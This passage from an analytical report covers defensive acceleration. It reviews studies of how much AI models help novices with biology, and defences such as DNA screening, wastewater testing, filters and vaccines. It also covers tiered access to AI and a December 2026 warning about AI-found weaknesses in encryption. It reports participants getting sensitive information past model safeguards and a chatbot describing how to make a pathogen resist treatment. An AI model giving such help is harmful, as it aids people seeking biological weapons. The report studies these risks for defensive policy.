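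Lambert also argues that open models provide balance by helping defenders, as GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face. Joshua Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, partly agrees. He discusses in ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* why AI has so far favoured defenders, but also how states will turn open-weight models into powerful weapons by training them further. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he wants the debate to move beyond denying attackers access to frontier models.

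An open release in April would probably have done more damage than the autumn release did, mainly to users of well-maintained software. The five-month delay helped Firefox users a great deal because Mozilla fixed the browser's flaws and ships updates automatically. It helped people who rely on neglected software much less, since most of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to volunteers were still unfixed when GLM-5.3 came out.

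## Defensive acceleration, tested on biology

Defensive acceleration is the policy of speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before dangerous ones. Engineered pandemics are a hard test for it because doctors have no equivalent of a software update, which can repair millions of computers in a day. In a laboratory trial, AI models from mid-2025 gave novices little measurable help, but the trial was too small to rule out a useful boost. Clean indoor air and stocks of masks look like the most dependable defences because people can put them in place before an outbreak, but few buyers have enough reason to pay for them.

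### From Bostrom to Buterin

Nick Bostrom proposed "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. He argued that people who cannot stop a dangerous technology may still be able to change the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up the protective ones and slowing the harmful ones. If a fast way to make vaccines arrives five years before a cheap way to engineer viruses, the world is much safer than if the order is reversed.

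Anders Sandberg, in his chapter *Differential Technology Development*, traces the aim of defensive acceleration to the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who taught defensive warfare to cities under attack in the hope of making aggression impractical. In the 2022 paper *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs, Sandberg and two colleagues turned Bostrom's idea into advice for governments and other funders of research. They recommend looking at how technologies affect one another instead of judging each one alone. Some technologies reduce the risks of another, as a vaccine does, and others are safer substitutes, as solar power is for coal. Sandbrink and colleagues think the approach may be particularly promising for synthetic biology and AI.

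Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a wider audience and a political purpose. Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, calls his version "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He divides defence into four kinds:

- **Large-scale physical defence** includes anti-missile systems, but he thinks people underrate tools for living without long supply chains, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected.
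- **Biological defence** covers air filtering, tests, masks and vaccines.
- **Cyber defence** deals with attacks in which everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as a theft from a digital wallet.
- **Information defence** deals with cases in which people disagree about that, such as disputed claims on social media.

Buterin prefers these tools to central control because he thinks too many plans to save the world give a small group extreme and secretive power and trust it to behave well. He argues that people with good defences have less need of a protector, and credits Switzerland's mountains with helping it keep its unusually dispersed form of government. Similarly, he argues that faster vaccines would reduce the pressure to police people who spread a disease. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, adds that central authorities are often dangerous themselves. For example, the World Health Organization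 took years to acknowledge that Covid spread through the air.

The criticism he found most compelling was that strong AI might arrive within about three years, before anyone could build all these defences. His first answer was legal liability for people who use AI to cause harm, and perhaps for the owners of badly secured equipment that an AI takes over. If that proved too weak, he would support an emergency power to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so a government could not easily exempt its own army.

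Buterin calls both measures temporary, since a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, developers would make up for a 90 per cent cut in computing power in about two years and a 99 per cent cut in about four. Having fewer chips would probably slow research, so catching up would take longer. Even so, the cut would mainly help people who were already building defences.

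### How much AI helps a novice

Successful biological attacks are very rare. One reason, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, is that people who want to commit mass murder seldom have the expertise and resources to make a biological weapon. The fear is that AI will supply the expertise.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" rules, partly because novices in the company's own trials had planned noticeably better with the model's help. These ratings are precautions and do not show that the danger exists. The companies also rate their own products, and earlier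 trials of this kind sometimes had only eight to ten participants.

Independent computer-based tests suggest that AI helps novices substantially. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little biology experience difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Almost 90 per cent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

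The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On a test of 322 questions about fixing failed virology experiments, experts scored 22 per cent on average, novices with AI 28 per cent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent. Part of the gap between the novices and the models arises because the novices had older models, but Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern within their own study.

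Getting correct answers from an AI model does not ensure that a novice can carry out an experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help novices with laboratory work. The study, run in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, the participants worked on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Staff gave them safety training and a stocked laboratory but no instructions.

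| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Grew human cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew human cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference on the core tasks was not statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, more of the AI group than the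 internet group completed the step.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. The models also hindered participants with plausible but wrong answers, according to one of the trial's authors, and a later SecureBio and RAND study of the participants' conversations reached a similar conclusion, as Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports. The trial is therefore a poor guide to later models, which may make fewer mistakes even if they still cannot teach manual skill.

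The trial also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, so even the nine people who completed the core tasks had not shown that they could make a weapon. It did not test trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and might gain more from it. For the timing rule, the evidence supports adding some months to L, the attackers' delay, for a novice to learn the work, but it gives no good reason to add years.

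### Screening DNA orders

An attacker who wants to make a virus from its genetic code needs DNA, which many laboratories order from specialised companies. Buterin noted in 2023 that a customer could design a sequence and receive the DNA within five days. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences and check who is buying.

The United States has imposed new rules on such orders, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Screening is cheap compared with most public health measures because software does the first comparison and people follow up only on the suspicious orders. If a supplier received 10,000 orders a day, the software flagged one in 200, and each flagged order took an hour to review, the supplier would need about six full-time staff.

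Much of the software already exists, so the time to deploy it depends mostly on governments. If a law takes a year to pass and suppliers need another six months to comply, A is 18 months. If L is the lag of open-weight models, roughly six months, people would be exposed for about 12 months.

Even if 95 per cent of DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can look for one that doesn't, perhaps in a country that doesn't require screening. Checking orders against a list of known threats may also miss a new sequence designed by an AI. But screening works whichever model the attacker used, including a stolen or open-weight one. It is a form of denial that may last longer than restricting access to models, because someone has to manufacture and ship the DNA.

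### Detecting an outbreak

If an attacker gets past the screening, defenders need to notice the disease quickly. Hospitals may see only a few odd cases at first, and many infected people never go to one. Laboratories can also test sewage for genetic material from pathogens, and programs such as EPIWATCH search public information for signs of an epidemic. The startup Radical Numerics claims its AI model can recognise natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

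Each day of delay in detecting an outbreak matters because cases grow exponentially. Suppose each infected person infects three others and each round of infection takes five days. Officials who discover the outbreak ten days earlier face a ninth as many new cases. Discovering it a month (six rounds) earlier reduces the number by a factor of 729.

Testing sewage can be inexpensive because one sample covers everyone connected to the same system. A city of a million people that tested five treatment plants twice a week at $500 a test would spend $260,000 a year, or 26 cents per resident. Setting up laboratories and training staff takes longer than buying the tests. If a country needed two years to cover its large cities, the timing rule would give 18 months of exposure with a six-month L. The rule overstates the exposure here, because a half-finished network would still catch many outbreaks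 that passed through the cities it covered.

Governments differ in how seriously they take this work. The Trump administration has scaled back some biodefence funding and oversight and left important federal posts empty, according to New York Times reporting cited in SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's tasks include speeding up work on vaccines and medicines and preventing misuse.

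### Clean air and masks

Clean air can slow a disease before anyone has identified it. Filters and ventilation remove infectious particles whatever virus they carry, so changing a virus's genes to defeat a vaccine does not also get it through a filter. Ordinary filters are already on sale. Far-UVC lamps, which kill airborne germs with a type of ultraviolet light, were among the research projects supported in 2023 by Balvi, a fund Buterin writes about. In his 2025 essay, Buterin saw growing recognition of the value of healthy indoor air, but most buildings are still a long way from having it.

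The effect of several defences can be written as

R = R₀ × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here R₀ is the number of people each case infects without any defences, a is the share of infections that clean air prevents, and b is the share of the rest that masks and staying at home prevent. An outbreak shrinks when R is below 1. If R₀ is 3, clean air that prevents half of all infections lowers R to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people also take precautions, and each causes two-thirds fewer infections as a result, b is 40 per cent and R falls to 0.9. The disease then dies out without a vaccine, although neither defence would stop it alone.

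Buterin imagines this kind of result in a story set in 2042. Most people rely on filtered air, while 60 per cent also wear a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak ends after two months. The story is an illustration, and whether the defences work depends on how contagious he makes the disease. Clean air also does little against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects.

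Portable filters could reach most classrooms and clinics within a couple of years if governments bought them. Two $200 machines in a room of 25 pupils would cost $16 per pupil, plus electricity and new filters. Refitting whole buildings takes far longer. If owners replaced ventilation systems only when they wore out, after about 15 years, half of all buildings would still have their old systems after seven and a half years. With an L of six months, those buildings would by then have been exposed for about seven years.

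Masks are quicker. A government could equip ten million essential workers, such as nurses, power workers and lorry drivers, with $30 reusable respirators for $300 million. If manufacturing and delivery took a year, exposure would last six months. The government has to buy the masks before an outbreak, because once one starts every country orders at the same time, as happened with Covid. Good masks also keep hospitals and power stations running when the disease is spreading too fast for anything else to stop it.

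### Vaccines and treatments

Vaccines are the closest thing biology has to a software update, but people have to design, test and manufacture each one, then persuade the public to take it. Chinese scientists published the Covid virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain gave the public the first fully tested vaccine about 11 months later, in December. Buterin wants to shorten the whole process to a month, with open designs that local factories can make and needle-free sprays. AI may help most with design, which wasn't the slowest step for Covid.

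The table shows why clean air and masks matter so much while people wait. It starts with one case, uses the same five-day rounds, and gives the number of new cases in the latest round.

| People each case infects | After 1 month | After 100 days | After 11 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | billions | outbreak has run its course |
| 1.5 | 11 | about 3,300 | outbreak has run its course |
| 1.2 | 3 | 38 | about 170,000 |

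The calculation leaves out immunity, so it greatly overstates the largest outbreaks. If each case causes three infections, even a vaccine that took 100 days would be too late for most people, but if each causes 1.2, a vaccine after 11 months could still protect nearly everyone.

The timing rule needs an adjustment here because part of A begins only when scientists know which pathogen they face. Denying attackers AI for another year doesn't directly shorten that part, but scientists can use the year to test vaccines against whole families of viruses, and governments can use it to build spare factories. The remaining work after an outbreak starts might then take months instead of nearly a year. If an attacker later releases a different pathogen, defenders will have to repeat some of that work.

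Treatments have a similar weakness. A government can store antiviral drugs and antibiotics for years, but an attacker might choose a disease they do not cure. SFist reported that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tests chatbots for AI companies, said one chatbot described how to make a known pathogen resist treatment. He thought the safeguards the company added afterwards were insufficient. AI companies reply that such answers reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm. That does not fully address the problem, because gathering scattered information is itself useful to someone without training.

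### Defences that attackers can use

Some protective research also gives attackers new tools. Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August that AI had helped design complete genomes for viruses that infected and killed bacteria. Such viruses might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher who has worked on the AI models, acknowledges that newer versions might help create toxins as well as proteins that fight cancer.

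Buterin accepts that some technologies will be hard to classify, but argues that unclear cases do not defeat the principle. This is a fair answer for funders, who can begin with clear cases such as air filters and mask stockpiles, which neither serve as weapons nor teach an attacker anything. It works less well for vaccine research and biological design tools, where Buterin's preference for open publication could conflict with his preference for defence. He reports that Balvi insists on open-source projects, which helps poor countries make their own vaccines but leaves no way to withdraw a method that turns out to be dangerous. A funder could publish the designs of filters and tests freely and share the riskiest methods only with vetted laboratories, though this would sacrifice some of the openness he values.

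### Who pays and who is protected

New defences tend to reach rich places first. Wealthy countries bought most of the early Covid vaccines, and a well-funded office will probably get better ventilation than a crowded clinic. A software company can give every user the same fix for almost nothing, but the cost of masks rises in proportion to the number supplied. Balvi has funded air filtering in India and Sri Lanka, and local production could lower the price of vaccines. Rich countries also have a selfish reason to help, because a disease that keeps spreading in unprotected places can return to them by air.

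Markets also underfund protection, even in rich countries. Suppose cleaner air in an office costs its owner $1,000 a year, saves the owner $400 in sick leave and saves everyone else $2,000 by preventing infections. The investment is worth making, but the owner would lose $600. Governments can correct this with subsidies or building standards. Buterin worries that officials and insiders would choose the wrong projects, so he proposes "deep funding", in which human jurors compare pairs of projects and competing AI models extend the jurors' judgements to thousands of others. The method may help find neglected research, but it seems less suited to buying masks and filters, where governments already know what they need and mainly lack the will to pay.

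Some attacks may have no defence that a country can afford. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who trained as a biologist, has said he worries most about biological weapons because they are so destructive and hard to defend against. Threats of retaliation offer little help because, as Buterin points out, an attacker can release a virus without revealing who made it. Methods for tracing a pathogen to its maker have improved since the anthrax letters of 2001, but the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense still does not consider the United States fully ready to identify the next attacker.

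The cheap defences are still worth having, because they would stop or weaken many other attacks, as well as natural pandemics. Buterin hopes to gain one or two years by cutting computing power. That would be enough time to stockpile masks and put portable filters in schools, but far too little to refit a country's buildings.

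## Tiered access and the cryptography warning of December 2026

A society that needs years to refit its buildings or replace its software can try to gain time through tiered access, also called differential access. In December 2026, after AI developers privately reported discoveries that affect some of the encryption in everyday use, the US government similarly withheld the details and urged organisations to upgrade. The details may stay secret for some months, but many upgrades will take years, and secrecy does little to protect messages that spies have already copied.

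### Where to interrupt an attack

Helen Toner's adaptation buffer is a period for preparing defences, and Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to plan how to use it. They trace harm from AI through five steps: a developer creates a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Measures at the first two steps change what AI can do or who can have it. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the last three steps adaptation, because these reduce the damage even if the capability spreads. The table applies the five steps to an AI that can break encryption.

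| Step | Type of measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Limit what developers build | Keep models away from code-breaking problems |
| Spread | Limit who has it | Let only vetted researchers use the model |
| Use | Avoidance | Make it harder to copy other people's messages |
| Initial harm | Defence | Replace the weak encryption |
| Wider damage | Remedy | Change any passwords the stolen messages contain |

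Bernardi and colleagues want governments and companies to work through a cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring the result. They recommend staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually, partly because watching the first users helps everyone else prepare. They also want governments to encourage companies to offer defenders better AI than attackers can get.

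They warn that limiting a capability also blocks good uses. Removing a model's knowledge of virology, for example, hinders medical students as well as terrorists. They do not assess how well any particular measure would work, so their framework is more useful for finding gaps in a plan than for choosing between measures.

### Choosing who gets access

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak are working examples of tiered access to AI. Customers in the Daybreak Red tier can use GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work.

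Any such programme will make mistakes about whom to admit. Suppose 10,000 people apply, of whom 100 are criminals and the rest are defenders. If the staff turn away 90 per cent of the criminals and 10 per cent of the defenders, they admit ten criminals and refuse 990 defenders. Stricter checks might stop 99 per cent of the criminals but refuse 30 per cent of the defenders, so that one criminal gets in and 2,970 defenders are refused. The stricter checks would therefore keep out nine more criminals and 1,980 more defenders. That could be worthwhile for a model that helps people make pathogens, but it makes much less sense for a hacking model if criminals can download something similar a few months later.

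The mistakes also affect some defenders more than others. A large bank can easily prove what it is and why it needs the model, but a volunteer who maintains a popular program may have no employer to vouch for them. Defenders who are refused access can use a weaker model or, as Hugging Face did in July, an open-weight one. The programme could also have an approved company scan their code and send them the repairs.

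### Anthropic's lattice papers

The two main jobs of encryption software are scrambling messages so that only the recipient can read them and checking digital signatures, which prove that a website or software update is genuine. Both rely on mathematical problems that are extremely hard to solve without a secret key. Most systems have long used either RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring huge numbers, or elliptic curves, which rely on a different problem and need much shorter keys.

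A quantum computer, which calculates using the physics of tiny particles, could solve both problems if it were large enough. Nobody has built one that large, but the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has already approved "post-quantum" replacements. Two of the main ones are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

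On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, reporting results it had found using unreleased Claude models. The main result was a way for a quantum computer to solve some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than known methods, but only when the keys are far longer than anyone uses. Such results are common in mathematics. For example, a method that takes 1,000 × n steps is slower than one that takes n² steps until n passes 1,000. At real key sizes Anthropic's method is much slower than existing ones, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026).

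Three independent researchers called the attack completely impractical in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). It would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Anthropic still says the papers lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, and raise its confidence in unstructured ones. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, worries that future technology might exploit the weakness.

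Anthropic had shown drafts to the government and a few cryptographers, and this caution helped start a panic. On 26 November *Nature* published a story speculating about a devastating breakthrough. Then a website for a Cryptography Incident Review Group appeared, listing respected cryptographers and promising a statement. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, notes the irony that people took a group set up to give calm advice as evidence of a catastrophe. In its statement, the group reported no practical break in any standard in use.

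### The warning of 2 December

Two days after the papers came out, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the civilian cyberdefence agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed in a separate warning that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. After consulting the companies, the agencies judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat. But they expect criminals and hostile states to get similarly capable AI eventually and want industry and government to upgrade faster, according to The Paypers. The NSA separately told the owners of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography at once. That evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a joint statement supporting the advice.

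Officials have not said which algorithms are affected, how an attack would work, what it would cost or whether it needs a quantum computer. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned different algorithms from those in Anthropic's papers. He did not expect criminals to be able to use it. Clubic's *L'IA menace-t-elle nos systèmes de chiffrement ?* cites a Financial Times report that the discoveries came from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to that report, two people with knowledge of the matter said the discoveries had not broken RSA-2048, the most familiar form of RSA.

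The NSA told organisations to look for several kinds of algorithm, including every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521. That includes P-256 and Curve25519, the 256-bit curves that protect much of the internet. The agency also accepted RSA and P-384 as temporary substitutes. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers from this advice, in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, although an attack may be so expensive that few organisations could carry it out.

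The next day Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate companies' P-256 keys. This fits Valsorda's inference, and Google was among the companies reportedly briefed, but it may have been following the NSA's list. Valsorda's inference is the best available explanation, though no official had confirmed it by 4 December.

### Who knew what

The government and the companies had in effect sorted people into tiers. The table is based on press reports, relayed by Clubic, that rely partly on unnamed sources.

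| Group | What it reportedly got |
|---|---|
| Small teams at OpenAI and Anthropic | The discoveries, and an NSA request to continue only in close coordination with it |
| Britain's NCSC | Information from American officials through classified channels |
| Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | A briefing before they signed the joint statement |
| Everyone else | Advice on what to replace, without the reason |

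The six briefed companies were sensible choices because they can upgrade browsers, phones and cloud services for billions of people. But a heart monitor manufacturer also has to decide whether to replace its encryption this year, without knowing how urgent that is. According to Newmoney's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, large companies have asked the government to explain the threat and release more of the findings. Publishing specific weaknesses could also help attackers exploit them.

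Partial information was also costly. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. That goes further than the NSA's advice, which still allows RSA as a stopgap. Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, and the currency's price fell by as much as 14 per cent after his posts. The whole cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours, according to Reuters figures cited in *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (Torpey, 2026).

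### How long the secret can last

A mathematical attack is harder to guard than a model's weights, because limits on outgoing data cannot protect an idea that might fit on a few pages or in one person's memory.

Other people can find the same attack independently, and they learn from a warning that there is something to find. Suppose five outside groups each have an independent 2 per cent chance of finding it in any month. The chance that none succeeds within six months is 0.98^30, or about 55 per cent. If the warning doubles each group's monthly chance because the group now knows where to look, that figure falls to 29 per cent. The warning can still be worthwhile under the timing rule. If attackers find the attack six months earlier but defenders finish two years earlier, the period of exposure is 18 months shorter.

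Attackers who rely on open-weight models may have to wait longer. Those models trail closed ones by about four to seven months in hacking, but nobody has measured the lag in code-breaking. If the discoveries came from unreleased models, as the lattice results did, the delay could be longer still. A foreign intelligence agency with good mathematicians and its own AI does not have to wait for others to release a model.

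In *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, the blogger Andy Wang (2026) speculates that the NSA knew of an expensive attack by 2015 and could keep it quiet until AI models showed that they could find it too. The NSA's list that year of algorithms approved for top-secret information left out P-256, and the stronger algorithms on it are the ones the agency still accepts. This evidence is thin, since the NSA could have dropped P-256 just to have a larger safety margin. If Wang is right, a few specialists can keep a result secret for a decade, but probably not once many people have capable AI.

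The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research before continuing it with small teams. A pause reduces the number of people who might leak a result, but it does not apply to developers in other countries. It also delays defenders' search for further weaknesses. Valsorda is planning for the possibility that attacks on elliptic curves or RSA improve within weeks or months, and he would need to know early if P-384 was next. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer in the review group, wants researchers to put far more effort into attacking today's encryption, because that is how they learn which encryption to trust.

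### How long the upgrade takes

Cloudflare began moving to post-quantum cryptography in 2019 and says 73 per cent of human traffic to its network now has post-quantum encryption (Xataka's *"Hay cosas peores" que romper RSA-2048*). The company has brought its target for finishing the move forward from 2029 to 2027 (IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'*).

Signatures are harder to replace than encryption. A browser and a website can start using ML-KEM as soon as both support it. But a browser that accepts both old and new signatures is still vulnerable to forgeries of the old ones. A bank therefore gains little from a stronger certificate, the file that proves its website is genuine, until browsers reject the weak ones.

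From 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning to visitors to any site whose certificate depends on a certificate company's P-256 key, according to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026). Google gave website owners 102 days' notice. It estimates that such keys signed 27.5 per cent of new certificates in November, according to UA.News' *Chrome припинить довіру до частини HTTPS-сертифікатів 15 березня*. Many owners may have to switch twice, because post-quantum certificates for websites will not be available until early 2027 and some owners will use RSA or P-384 in the meantime. Google's target for completing its own post-quantum transition was 2029, according to Help Net Security's *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline* (2026).

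Governments had planned to take much longer. According to Mondaq, rules that predate the warning require American agencies to buy only quantum-resistant equipment for national security systems from 2027, and all such systems must be quantum-resistant by 2035. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 to speed up the change. According to a House Republican Policy Committee summary, it requires each agency to appoint someone to lead its migration. Britain's NCSC kept its existing timetable after the December warning.

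If a capable attacker gets the secret after 12 months and a factory needs five years to replace its control equipment, the factory is exposed for four years. The NSA advises owners to isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix immediately. This is good advice for a factory, which may be able to run without an internet connection, but a payment terminal needs a connection to work.

Haste also makes the new encryption depend heavily on structured lattices. The most widely available replacement is a hybrid that combines Curve25519 with ML-KEM, so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA used to advise against hybrids but now allows this one. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, though, Curve25519 may add little protection, and security would depend mostly on ML-KEM. ML-KEM uses structured lattices, which Anthropic now trusts somewhat less in the long run, but it is still far safer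 than a curve with a practical attack against it. The review group recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that their owners can quickly replace any one scheme.

### Messages already collected

Spies can copy encrypted messages now and keep them until they find a way to read them. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. If someone sends a message in year T, it needs to stay secret for S years, and an attacker learns to break its encryption in year B, then

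years of exposure = T + S − B, or zero if that is negative.

The table shows the result for messages copied in 2026, depending on whether the attacker can break the encryption in 2028 or in 2030.

| Content | Must stay secret for | Exposed if B = 2028 | Exposed if B = 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login code | a few minutes | none | none |
| Plans for a new product | 3 years | 1 year | none |
| Name of an informant | 10 years | 8 years | 6 years |
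| Medical record | 40 years | 38 years | 36 years |

The formula omits the date the sender upgrades, because new encryption protects only later messages. Keeping the attack secret for two more years fully protects the product plans but hardly helps the patient. Signatures are different, because a forgery has to fool somebody when it is used. An attacker who learns to forge P-256 signatures in 2028 can't use them to impersonate a bank to a browser that stopped accepting them in 2027.

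Cost may limit the damage for a while. If reading one conversation cost $1 million in computing, an intelligence agency would target diplomats rather than online shoppers. But attacks usually get cheaper, and the agency can store the shoppers' messages until it can afford to read them.

Once an attacker has a copy of the data, it is too late for what Bernardi and colleagues call defence, and only remedies remain. An organisation can change passwords and account numbers that appeared in old messages, and a police force can move an informant, but nobody can change a patient's medical history. The December advice was mainly about replacing encryption, so organisations have to work out for themselves which old secrets need attention.

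### Setting the rules in advance

**What triggers a restriction.** Officials in December were responding to discoveries that had already been made. OpenAI had acted in November, when its research chief, Mark Chen, reportedly warned staff not to use internal models without permission on mathematical problems that could lead to broken encryption. Restricting a topic reduces the number of people who learn a dangerous result, but it can miss one that comes out of unrelated mathematics. A developer could also test each new model on old encryption schemes that have already been broken, and tighten access if a model breaks them without help.

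**Who decides.** The NSA has the expertise, but it also spies on foreign communications, so it has a reason to want some weaknesses left unfixed. The companies compete and gain publicity from impressive discoveries. Independent cryptographers have less of a stake in either spying or publicity, and the review group lets them speak as a group. Including a few of them in each decision would make it easier to trust, although each additional person could leak information.

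The agencies have not said when they will publish the details. Waiting until the last old system is gone could take until 2035 or later, and outside researchers could not check the claims in the meantime. A better rule would end the restriction on a fixed date, or earlier if most important systems have upgraded or somebody else has found the attack. Chrome's March deadline would be a good time for a first review, because it closes off one of the main ways to use a forged P-256 signature.

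It is hard to tell when withholding the details of an attack has failed, because someone who decrypts a copied message leaves no trace on the victim's computer. Forgery is easier to detect, since a certificate company might find its signature on a certificate it never issued, or thieves might empty a cryptocurrency account whose owner had kept the key offline. Either discovery would probably come too late to prevent serious harm. Testers who know the attack could get an earlier warning by checking whether each new open-weight model can find it too. Once one can, withholding the details hinders defenders more than attackers.
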